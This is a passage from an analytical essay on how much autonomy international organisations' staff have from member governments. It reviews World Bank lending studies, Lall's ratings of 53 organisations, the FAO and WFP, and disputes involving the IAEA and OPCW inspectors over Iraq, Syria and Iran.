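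By contrast, UN votes, American aid and Security Council seats had no consistent effect at this stage. Malik and Stone expected this, since governments care about the size of a loan to an ally but have little reason to follow each payment for a sewage works. The companies are still lobbyists, not principals. But if the Treasury forwards a contractor's request without its own view of the project, the Bank's compliance shows what the contractor wanted and very little about American policy.

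### Friendship, need and bargaining power

UN votes record which side a country takes, but not how much it cares or why it voted that way. Copelovitch and Powers cite evidence that some governments vote with the United States because it can credibly threaten to cut their aid. In the voting data, these governments will look friendly to the United States.

A change of government could also explain why countries that vote with the United States receive loans with fewer conditions. Suppose a new finance minister cuts subsidies and privatises the state bank, while the new foreign minister begins to vote with the United States. The next loan will have fewer conditions because the government has already done much of what the World Bank would have asked. Clark and Dolan compare each country with itself, but this does not remove the problem, because the votes and the policies change together. They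 also allowed for the economic beliefs of each borrower's officials and found that voting was still associated with fewer conditions. However, their measure of those beliefs was a single average for each country from an earlier period, so it would not capture a change of government.

Borrowers can also win easier terms on their own. In the study of wording, policy loans had softer conditions when the borrower had more Chinese finance. An increase in that finance equal to 1 per cent of the borrower's national income was associated with a fall of about 0.4 in the stringency score. A government with another lender can turn down the Bank's loan, and the Bank's staff want to lend. Clark and Dolan found no clear effect of Chinese aid on the number of conditions, so such bargaining may also affect the wording of conditions more than their number.

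Some governments want conditions on their loans. A minister who hopes to end a subsidy can tell angry farmers that the World Bank insisted on it. A long list of conditions is a favour to that minister, though a researcher would count it as harsh treatment.

### From lending to inspecting

World Bank staff advance their careers by getting loans approved, so they have their own reason to compromise with borrowers, and a powerful member's wishes can influence a decision that was already flexible. Inspectors do not have to reach a deal with the country they visit, and they have less to negotiate when they find undeclared material.

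Small average effects also matter less in lending than in inspection. Half a condition more or less on each loan would hardly change what the Bank does, but an inspectorate could lose every member's confidence by hiding a single finding. An inspectorate would be harder to study too, because the Bank now publishes its loan conditions while inspectors often keep their findings secret.

The Bank's grading of its own projects is the closest of these activities to inspection, because it means judging what happened. The teams that had run the projects gave the inflated grades that Malik and Stone found. The Independent Evaluation Group checks every report and visits the site in about a third of cases. It disagrees with the team about a fifth of the time, and then usually lowers the grade. An inspectorate would have less reason than a project team to flatter the results, as long as its staff did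 not need the inspected government's goodwill for their next visit or job.

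## What do comparisons across many organisations show?

The World Bank and the IMF lend money that governments want, which gives powerful members a particular reason to interfere. Most international organisations have less to offer, so findings about lending may not apply to them. Researchers have therefore compared larger groups, ranging from eight organisations to more than fifty. Their results seem at first to conflict on whether it is good for an organisation to escape its members' control.

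### Why governments may be the obstacle

Vaubel expected staff with a lot of freedom to pursue bigger budgets, and Barnett and Finnemore expected them to follow their own routines even when these defeated the organisation's mission. Both accounts imply that independent organisations should perform worse than closely supervised ones. Lall argues that independent organisations should perform better, because he thinks governments are the main obstacle to good performance. In his view, governments agree on common aims when they found an organisation but later use it for national ends.

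Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. For example, a government may sincerely promise low inflation, then want lower interest rates just before an election. It can protect the promise by letting an independent central bank set rates. Lall doubts that governments can protect an international organisation in this way, because no higher authority will enforce the rules that make its staff independent. Breaking such rules does damage a government's reputation, so governments try to write rules that give staff enough freedom to work but leave governments enough control to defend their own interests. They often misjudge the balance, since they cannot know which interests will be at stake decades later. Amending the rules usually takes more than a simple majority, so governments often ignore them instead.

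Staff have interests of their own, but Lall thinks these usually coincide with the organisation's mandate. Officials who want a bigger budget are more likely to get one if donors think the organisation works, and many officials took the job because they believe in its aims. Lall's argument in *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) allows for the possibility that some officials may prefer bad policies, as long as officials on average support effective ones more than governments do. Barnett and Finnemore would dispute this, since they describe well-meaning professionals who undermine their own mission without any government causing them to.

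### Fifty-three organisations

To test his argument, Lall collected data on 46 intergovernmental organisations, five public–private partnerships and two non-governmental bodies that depend heavily on governments. More than three-quarters of the 53 worked on economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health.

He measured performance with ratings that the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments published between 2008 and 2013. The British and Australian ratings matter most to his findings. Each covered 41 organisations and scored them on six criteria, including results, attention to cost and openness.

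He measured actual autonomy mainly by surveying the heads of all 53 organisations. He asked whether the permanent staff propose new policies, draft the budget and prepare the agenda for the governing bodies, and whether those bodies usually decide by majority. He added the share of contributions that came from donors other than governments, and the share of income the organisation earned itself. Each of the six items is worth up to one point. His score for formal autonomy uses the same items but takes the answers from treaties and rules of procedure. For the two items on money, he gives a point if the rules permit such income, however little the organisation receives.

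An organisation could therefore score 6 on paper and little more than 1 in practice. Its rules might give staff all three tasks, let the council decide by majority and permit outside income. But governments might actually write the proposals and the budget themselves, leaving staff to prepare only the agenda, and might also insist on unanimity and supply nearly all the money.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.35, so formal autonomy accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in actual autonomy. Lall reports that this correlation is not statistically significant, although by the usual test a correlation of that size among 53 cases would be significant. Either way, formal autonomy is a poor guide to actual autonomy. In almost four-fifths of the organisations the two scores differed when rounded to whole points, and in about 40 per cent of those the gap was at least two points.

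He then estimated how the ratings changed with each kind of autonomy, allowing for an organisation's age, staff numbers and whether it had offices abroad. The figures in brackets are standard errors. Each government's ratings have their own scale, so the estimates are comparable only within a row.

| Ratings | Organisations | One more point of actual autonomy | One more point of formal autonomy |
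|---|---|---|---|
| British | 41 | 1.07 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.17) |
| Australian | 41 | 1.21 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.21) |
| Dutch | 31 | 0.56 (0.17) | −0.04 (0.18) |
| Swedish | 23 | 0.69 (0.16) | 0.03 (0.13) |
| Danish | 17 | 0.16 (0.26) | 0.11 (0.12) |
| Average of all five, from 0 to 1 | 53 | 0.11 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.02) |

Organisations with more actual autonomy had clearly better ratings in five of the six models. The exception is the Danish model, which has only 17 cases. Formal autonomy made no clear difference in any of the six. The British figures are compatible with an effect of formal autonomy of up to about 0.5, less than half the estimate for actual autonomy, which suggests that the lack of a clear difference is not just due to noisy data.

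### Two food agencies

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) appear formally similar, but the WFP had the eighth-highest rating among the organisations that the British and Australian governments assessed, while the FAO had the fifth-lowest. Lall used archives and interviews in Rome to find out why their ratings differed.

When governments founded the FAO in 1945, they gave its director-general the right to propose action, draft the budget and set the agenda. Committees of government delegates now do most of these tasks, and a senior official told Lall that what member states do differs from the rules. The constitution requires only a majority vote for most decisions, but governments almost always decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

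Western food exporters, above all the United States, worried that helping hungry countries would reduce their sales. They vetoed plans by the staff of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for a world food reserve, including one in 1946, because they feared a reserve would lower prices. In 1954 they got the FAO's council to endorse guidelines forbidding food aid that displaced a country's commercial imports. When developing countries later joined in large numbers and demanded more aid, rich members began to delay or withhold their contributions, and sometimes threatened to leave.

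The UN and the FAO set up the WFP in 1962 to deliver food aid, and its staff have kept the powers its rules gave them. They write its plans and budget, and the board approves almost all their proposals without changes. During the Cold War they won approval for projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, the largest donor. In most of these cases the United States did not block consensus because it expected to lose a vote. Researchers whom Lall cites found that the WFP's aid closely follows recipient countries' needs and has little to do with donors' political interests.

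Lall attributes this independence partly to alliances. The WFP works with about 1,250 non-governmental organisations, which distribute its food and have good reason to defend it. Together, these partners spend about 82 times as much as the WFP, compared with only seven times for the FAO's partners. Donors with farm surpluses wanted the WFP to keep shipping food from their own countries, which is slow and can lower prices for farmers where the food arrives. Charities such as CARE and Save the Children lobbied in the United States for food to be bought nearer the crisis. By the time Lall wrote, local and regional purchases supplied more than three-quarters of the WFP's food.

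Lall's other explanation is technical complexity. The WFP may have to buy food in several countries and move it to a disaster area within days, and delegates cannot easily rewrite a plan that only logistics specialists fully understand. In 2011 more than half of the WFP's senior managers had a graduate qualification in engineering or business administration, while only one senior manager at the FAO had a graduate qualification in agricultural science or public health. Principal-agent theorists usually argue that such a gap in knowledge lets staff escape supervision. Lall agrees, but expects the organisation to work better as a result.

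The same two factors predicted actual autonomy across all 53 organisations. Staff had more autonomy when they had well-funded partners who shared their aims and took a real part in the work. They also had more when they did their own research or when more of their senior managers held degrees in the organisation's field.

The two food agencies illustrate Lall's argument but do not prove it. Donors other than governments provided 15 per cent of the WFP's contributions and 12 per cent of the FAO's, so private money can explain little of the difference between the agencies. Lall also credits the WFP with spending about 7 per cent of its budget on administration, against about a fifth at the FAO. But an agency that ships millions of tonnes of food will have lower overheads than one that mostly compiles statistics and gives advice. Jankauskas concluded in his dissertation that relations between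 the WFP's staff and members rested on trust. If so, the staff may have had less interference to resist than Lall suggests.

### Objections and replies

Governments wrote the ratings, and might have favoured organisations that served their interests. Lall replies that the five sets of ratings broadly agree with each other, with an average correlation of 0.49. The ratings also agree with surveys of opinion in developing countries by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of donor governments. In the later book, Lall adds that a biased government would presumably give higher marks to organisations it controls, which would make the advantage of autonomy look smaller than it is.

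The second reply is stronger than the first, because the assessments were not independent. All five governments used MOPAN's surveys as a source, and the Danish and Dutch assessments also drew on the British one, so some of the agreement came from this overlap in sources.

The ratings also came from donors, Britain and Australia, with aims of their own. Their assessors asked whether an organisation delivered results, which is close to asking whether it fulfilled its mandate, but a critic could say that Lall measured what a few rich members wanted at the time. Even then, his finding would count against the view that independent staff ignore their members, since these members gave higher ratings to organisations that governments controlled less.

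Another objection is that good performance may lead to autonomy. Governments may relax their control over an organisation that does well. Private donors also prefer to give to such organisations, and their donations directly raise the autonomy score. The 2017 data cover organisations at roughly one point in time, so they cannot show whether the performance or the autonomy came first.

In that study, Lall answered by isolating the part of actual autonomy that technical complexity predicts, and found that this part was also associated with better ratings. The method works only if complexity affects performance solely through autonomy, which he accepts he cannot verify. That assumption is doubtful because one of his measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with relevant degrees, and well-qualified managers may simply run an organisation better.

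For the book, Lall extended the data to 54 organisations and to ratings from 2008 to 2018, which gave him 293 yearly observations. He also added MOPAN's own assessment to the five national ones. He then used a model that allows autonomy and performance to affect each other. He found that each affects the other, but that autonomy has the larger and more consistent effect. This is a better answer, although he says that his tests cannot fully establish what causes what.

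The link between rules and practice disappeared in the larger dataset, where the correlation between formal and actual autonomy was −0.05. But the gap did not always come from government interference. Staff tended to have more power over policies, budgets and agendas than the rules gave them, and almost half the organisations had a governing body that was supposed to vote by majority but worked by consensus. Lall also scored the rules as zero where they did not cover an issue, so some of the mismatch reflects incomplete rules rather than governments breaking them.

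The last objection is that the sample may not be representative, since donors assess the bodies they fund. Lall found that his sample covered a similar mix of subjects to intergovernmental organisations in general, except that humanitarian bodies were overrepresented. He still advises caution about applying the results to small or regional organisations. A bigger gap for the study of verification is that the 54 organisations include neither the IAEA nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

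About a quarter of the bodies in the sample monitor whether governments comply with policies. These bodies tended to have less actual autonomy, with a correlation of −0.35, and lower ratings in all six assessments. In the book, Lall replaced technical complexity with a broader idea, that staff gain autonomy from tasks that governments find hard to oversee, such as running field operations. He classes monitoring compliance as easy to oversee. Arms inspectors work in the field with specialist equipment, so they may be harder to oversee than the monitors in his data. But the WFP's independence is not good evidence that an inspectorate would have the same protection.

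### Do decisions follow the problem?

An organisation may have good ratings and still not act when the problem it was set up to address gets worse. *When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* found that the eight organisations it studied did respond to armed conflicts between 1980 and 2015, and that the severity of a conflict explained their decisions better than dependence or differences in power. A study of the UN Security Council with more detailed data gave the same result.

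The finding is evidence against the simplest version of realism, which predicts that power matters most. Severity was the main influence, but power may also have had some. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution. If one of them blocked action on a single terrible war, the Council's decisions could still follow severity across all the others.

The result is also weak evidence about secretariats. Governments vote on the Security Council's resolutions, so a response to a worsening war shows that enough members agreed to act. They may have agreed because severe wars drive refugees across borders and fill the news. If so, the war's severity affected the decision by changing what members wanted. To separate the effect of severity from the effect of members' wishes, a researcher would need wars that grew worse while governments lost interest.

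In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) counted decisions to measure how fast the policy output of 30 organisations grew each year between 1980 and 2011. They found that formal design affected that growth. Output grew faster where governments pooled authority, for instance by deciding by majority. Delegation to independent bodies also had a positive effect on growth where outside groups had greater access.

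This may not contradict Lall's finding that formal rules make no clear difference, because Sommerer and colleagues measured how much an organisation decides, while Lall used donors' ratings of how well it works. The FAO could pass twice as many resolutions without reducing hunger. Lall also combined six rules into one score, which could have hidden a real effect of majority voting.

### Signs of slack in UN bodies

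Measuring slack directly requires knowing what members wanted. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) instead inferred it from what members did afterwards. They looked for four reactions: hiring someone to evaluate the secretariat, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget and cutting its staff. An organisation scored 1 for three or more of these reactions, 0.7 for two, 0.3 for one and 0 for none, with some adjustment for how much emphasis a reaction received. The evidence came mainly from reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that reviews UN organisations.

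They compared sixteen organisations, including the IAEA and the World Health Organization, and counted the World Tourism Organization twice because its structure had changed. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions associated with an outcome rather than estimating a separate effect for each condition. This suits a theory in which a feature matters only alongside others.

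Two combinations went with slack:

- staffing rules that favour the secretariat, together with wide access for outside groups such as charities and companies
- staffing rules that favour the secretariat, together with a vague mandate and decisions spread among many departments

Staffing rules favour the secretariat when it recruits career professionals by competition, and governments when they lend their own officials or influence who is hired. Heldt and colleagues expect professionals to develop a common outlook that may differ from what members want. Outside groups can then strengthen these professionals with information and support. A vague mandate gives them room for interpretation, and when many departments share the decisions, the director can blame one department if members complain. Staffing rules that favour the secretariat appear in both combinations and are close to a necessary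 condition for slack.

Only the WFP and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members take part in its daily management, showed no sign of slack. The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) had the maximum score for slack. The inspectors described it as badly managed, with members who had lost interest, and its extra contributions fell from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010.

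UNCTAD's score shows the weakness of measuring slack by members' reactions. A financial crisis hit donors in the same years, and donors may also cut funding to a body that performs badly even if it has not disobeyed them. UNCTAD was among the five lowest-rated organisations in the data Lall assembled for his book. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that cuts can have other causes and that members may leave some slack unpunished, so they used four signs and checked them against other evidence.

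The United States stopped paying its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, after Palestine became a member in 2011. Heldt and colleagues present this as a reaction to slippage by the secretariat, which had supported Palestine's admission. But Russia and the African and Arab governments had supported it too, so the United States had also lost a dispute with other members. A budget cut by one large contributor shows that this contributor was displeased, but the membership as a whole may have got what it wanted.

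### Control and inclination

Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, measured how tightly members control eight secretariats and how strongly the staff are inclined to get round that control. Staff under tighter control were not consistently less inclined to get round it. Some loosely controlled staff showed no strong inclination to do so, and some tightly controlled staff were not fully obedient.

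An earlier version of the study by Jankauskas and colleagues names four of the cases. The International Labour Organization and the UN refugee agency fitted the expected pattern. NATO's members controlled its staff less, yet the staff did not try to escape that control. At the IMF, the risk of slack was high although members controlled the staff closely. The earlier version points to mutual trust and perceptions of outside threats, while the published one emphasises how entrepreneurial the staff are.

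Staff may be inclined to slack without actually doing so. The IMF's staff may be ambitious and still do what members want because members watch them closely, in which case control works as the theory predicts. The study therefore shows less than its title suggests. It shows that the amount of control in an organisation is a poor guide to how its staff would like to behave, so a designer who wants obedient staff has to consider recruitment and trust as well as supervision.

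### Different standards, different answers

These studies use different standards to judge organisations.

| Study | What it measures | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lall | Donors' ratings of results, cost and management | The mandate, as donors see it |
| *When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* | Whether decisions follow the severity of conflicts | The problem |
| Heldt and colleagues | Members' attempts to monitor or punish staff | Members' present wishes, inferred from their reactions |
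| Jankauskas and colleagues | Members' control, and staff's inclination to escape it | Members' present wishes, without a count of actual departures |
| Sommerer and colleagues | Growth in the number of decisions | None of the three |

The studies seem to disagree most sharply about outside groups. Lall finds that alliances with these groups protect an organisation's autonomy and so improve its performance, while Heldt and colleagues find that giving them access can contribute to slack. Both findings can be right. When charities helped the WFP to buy food near a crisis instead of shipping American surpluses, they helped it to serve its mandate and to resist what its largest donor, the United States, had wanted. That counts as good performance if judged by the mandate, but as slack if judged by what the United States wanted before it changed its mind.

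Heldt and colleagues found no slack at the WFP, which fits this explanation, because they would record slack only if members had reacted with cuts or new monitoring. If a secretariat or its allies persuade members, the secretariat can depart from what they first wanted without this counting as slack in the data.

Two studies would contradict each other only if they judged the same decisions by the same standard and reached opposite results. Lall's argument would still be weakened if, in cases where members' wishes and the mandate differed, staff with more autonomy followed the mandate no more often than staff with less. His ratings cannot show whether this happens, because they assess whole organisations, and the members of a well-rated one may have wanted what the mandate required.

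## Whom have nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors answered to?

Lall's ratings could not show what staff do when members' wishes and the mandate differ. His data also left out the two main weapons inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons, inspects chemical sites and investigates reported attacks. Disputes involving the two inspectorates can help show what staff do in such cases, because governments often say publicly what they expect inspectors to find.

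### Who judges and who decides

In both organisations, staff collect and assess the evidence and governments decide what to do about it. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, take samples and study records and satellite pictures. The Director General reports the results to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 governments. The Board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agreement under which that country accepts inspection. If it finds a breach, the Board "shall report" it to the UN Security Council under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, according to ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Security Council can impose binding sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

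The OPCW has a Conference of all its members, an Executive Council of 41 governments and a Technical Secretariat. The secretariat must report any doubts about a member's compliance to the council, but cannot declare the member in breach. The treaty also forbids staff to "seek or receive instructions from any Government" and makes them responsible only to the Conference and the council. In principal-agent terms, members may direct the staff jointly, as a collective principal, but not individually, as multiple principals.

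An index of delegation published in 2010 measures such powers. It gives an organisation points for its tasks, its staff and budget, and its freedom to recruit, raise money and manage itself. Inspections that staff can start themselves earn more points than those that only a member can request. The IAEA scored 15.82 in 1958 and 19.56 in 1970, when a new treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons gave it much more to inspect. Its average for 1998 to 2007 was 27.60, about the same as the IMF's score in 2005. The scores for individual tasks are more useful here than the totals.

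| Power | Maximum | IAEA from 1998 | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing and setting rules | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Judging compliance | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Enforcement | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The OPCW's full marks for enforcement are misleading because the index counts the Conference and the council as part of the agent. Governments in those bodies hold the enforcement powers, such as suspending a member's rights and restricting chemical trade with it. One of the IAEA's three points for judging compliance likewise reflects a decision the Board makes. If the agent is the secretariat, those points measure pooling, not delegation, and a designer who relied on the table would overestimate what inspectors can do alone.

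The index also allows a rough test of realism. Between 1958 and 2006 the IAEA's score rose as the American share of world power fell, the opposite of what a realist would expect. But the results give little support to functionalism either, because the number of countries with nuclear weapons programmes did not predict the score. Two series that change slowly over fifty years will often appear related by chance, and the IAEA is only one organisation.

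### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq after a four-year absence. The IAEA looked for a nuclear weapons programme, while a separate UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The US government had declared that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which it thought were for enriching uranium, and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue.

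Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, reported to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. His staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They had found no evidence that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for anything but rockets, and had concluded that the documents behind reports of uranium deals between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. On 16 March the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq four days later without a new Security Council resolution. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

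This is strong evidence against the idea that staff simply follow the most powerful member, because the inspectors knew what the United States wanted before they reported, and the stakes were extremely high. It is weaker evidence that they ignored governments altogether, because their conclusion suited France, Germany and Russia. But an inconclusive report would have been enough for those countries to argue for more time, and ElBaradei went further by rejecting particular American claims. Later searches supported him, so the evidence probably mattered more to his staff than the politics did.

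In the winter of 2002–03, inspectors in Iraq certainly faced the pressure that Hawkins and colleagues described, but it did not change the IAEA's findings. The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found too little support. It dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him.

The war went ahead anyway, which a realist could fairly cite as evidence of the agency's limited power, but this does not explain the report. If inspectors follow the strongest member because it could otherwise ignore them, they should have given way when it was about to ignore them.

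### The removal of José Bustani

A year before the invasion, the United States had succeeded in removing José Bustani, a Brazilian who had become the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 members had reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign. The complaints about his management included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale.

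Bustani refused. *Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations, records the votes that followed. On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation but lost the vote. It then requested a special session of the Conference, which dismissed him on 22 April.

| | Executive Council | Conference |
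|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Support among votes cast for or against | 77% | 87% |
| Support including abstentions | 43% | 49% |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of votes cast for or against |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

In both votes, fewer than half of the governments present supported the United States. The council motion needed the votes of 28 of the 41 members, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, and the motion fell 11 votes short. The Conference did not count abstentions, and its motion passed. Each result would have been reversed under the other body's rule. Governments that wanted neither to support the dismissal nor to quarrel with the United States could protect Bustani by abstaining in the council, but not in the Conference.

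Bustani took the OPCW to the tribunal. He argued that members had given in to the United States, which he accused of threatening to withhold its contributions. The OPCW replied that the decision to dismiss him was political and outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. It denied that one country was solely responsible. It also claimed that members had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate, but Bustani pointed out that they had found his successor in two months.

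The tribunal ruled in his favour in 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the reasons are political, so a court can review it. It found that the Conference's stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in him, was too vague, and that he had not had a fair hearing before an independent body. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but held that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if members could dismiss a director whenever they liked.

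The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, less some deductions, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. He did not ask for his job back. The OPCW had to pay the award, so governments that had opposed the dismissal shared the cost. Such an award does little to deter a large contributor that badly wants a new director.

The case is harder to interpret than the Iraqi one because it did not begin with an inspection finding. Bustani has since said that the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Inspections there could have weakened the case for war. American officials blamed his management, and the tribunal did not decide between these accounts. His dismissal shows that a powerful member can remove a director if enough others do not oppose it. It also gave his successors good reason to be careful, but nobody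 has compared the secretariat's reports from before and after to see whether they changed.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

In 2018 Russia, too, lost a dispute over inspectors. The OPCW could then report whether somebody had used chemical weapons but not who, according to UN News (2018). A joint UN-OPCW investigation had the power to name those responsible in Syria, and had blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, Russia's ally, for several attacks. Russia ended that investigation in 2017 by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council.

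Western governments then tried the OPCW's Conference, where nobody has a veto. Britain and 11 other countries requested a special session on 29 May 2018 and had the necessary support within days (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On 27 June the Conference approved a British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, or 71 of 106. The Conference had rejected all five amendments proposed by opponents, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

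Under the decision's central passage, quoted in Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018), "the perpetrators, organisers, sponsors or otherwise involved should be identified" whenever an attack takes place on a member's territory. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation expressed "categorical disagreement" and accused the decision's supporters of politicising the organisation. The Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) adds that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the earlier joint investigation, because the OPCW had not created the body that conducted it.

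Russia tried again in November, but members voted 82 to 30 against a proposal to restrict the new power, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. Russia and its allies also forced a vote on the budget, which members usually approve by consensus, and lost. A new investigation team began work in 2019.

The staff had an interest in the result. The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the special session that no mechanism existed to hold users of chemical weapons fully accountable. Barnett and Finnemore would expect officials to welcome a larger role that drew on their expertise. But the majority wanted the same thing and made the decision itself, so this was not slack. A realist can explain the result by Western power, although Russia's power was the same in the Conference as in the Security Council, except that it had no veto in the Conference.

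The new team has since blamed Assad's forces for several attacks. In January 2026 it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). The Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, left the response to the UN and member governments. The consequences for Syria have been modest. In 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights, the first time it had done this to a member. It restored them in July 2026, after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

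The strongest doubts about the staff's independence concern a different attack, at Douma in April 2018. Two former inspectors objected to the official report, and leaked documents revealed a dispute inside the secretariat over whether the gas cylinders had been dropped from the air. The OPCW replied that the two had played minor roles and lacked access to later evidence. In 2023 its investigation team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The leaks show that some staff disagreed, which is normal in a difficult investigation, but not that a government dictated the result. Still, the OPCW would have been easier to believe if it had published the scientific disagreement itself.

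Assad's fall has allowed a partial check on the inspectors' work. For years they had doubted that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons. By January 2026 they had information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW's current head, Sabrina Dallafior, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) that inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May with the new government's help. Russia warned against hasty conclusions. The discovery shows that the inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration, but not who carried out each attack.

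### Iran since 2025

The present dispute at the IAEA began when inspectors found traces of uranium at places in Iran that the government had never declared as nuclear sites. The inspectors spent years asking for an explanation and did not get a credible one. The United States, Britain, France and Germany wanted the Board to find Iran in breach of its obligations, and Russia and China did not. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

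Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month because of the danger. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. These dates come from Tabnak's Persian text of a later agency report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, agreed new inspection procedures with Iran in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

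The Board took fifteen months to act on its own finding. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council in September and November 2025 and again in March 2026, according to ABP Live. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, diplomats told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Analysts thought the step largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. The governments caused this delay after the staff had reported, whereas in the invented inspectorate of the first section, a funder asked the director to withhold a finding for three months.

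Iran's foreign ministry told state television that the attacks were to blame for the country's supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came a day before the bombing and concerned much older traces. Iran's argument is stronger when applied to inspectors' access since the bombing, because few governments would readily show inspectors round sites that an enemy might bomb again.

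In September, Iran's mission in Vienna also accused the staff of "politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran complains that the agency failed to condemn the attacks. Grossi did tell the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, though in the Persian text of that passage he blames neither government.

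Grossi said in interviews in June 2025 that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a weapon. In October 2026 he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild the damaged plants. These statements were inconvenient for Israel and the United States, and they count against the charge of bias, since a secretariat that wanted to justify the bombing could have claimed that Iran was building a weapon. Argentina nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general in November 2025, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto a candidate for that post. His candidacy gave him a personal reason not to offend any of them, but no obvious reason to favour one side.

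When the agency reported on 13 November 2026, its inspectors did not know how much remained of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent that Iran had before the 2025 attacks. That was enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites, including its three enrichment plants. The agency is therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, though this does not mean that Iran has diverted anything.

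As of mid-November, Iran was still refusing access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and its other conditions were met, a deputy foreign minister said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran kept inspectors out of the sites that mattered most without dismissing them or cutting their budget, neither of which it could have done as a single member. Principal-agent theory explains little here, because control over access gives an inspected country power over inspectors even if it is not their principal.

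### Members' intelligence

Inspectors also depend on governments to tell them where to look. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA's Board later allowed the agency to use intelligence from member governments. A government that knows about a secret site may still hesitate to tell the agency, because the information could reveal a spy or the capabilities of a satellite.

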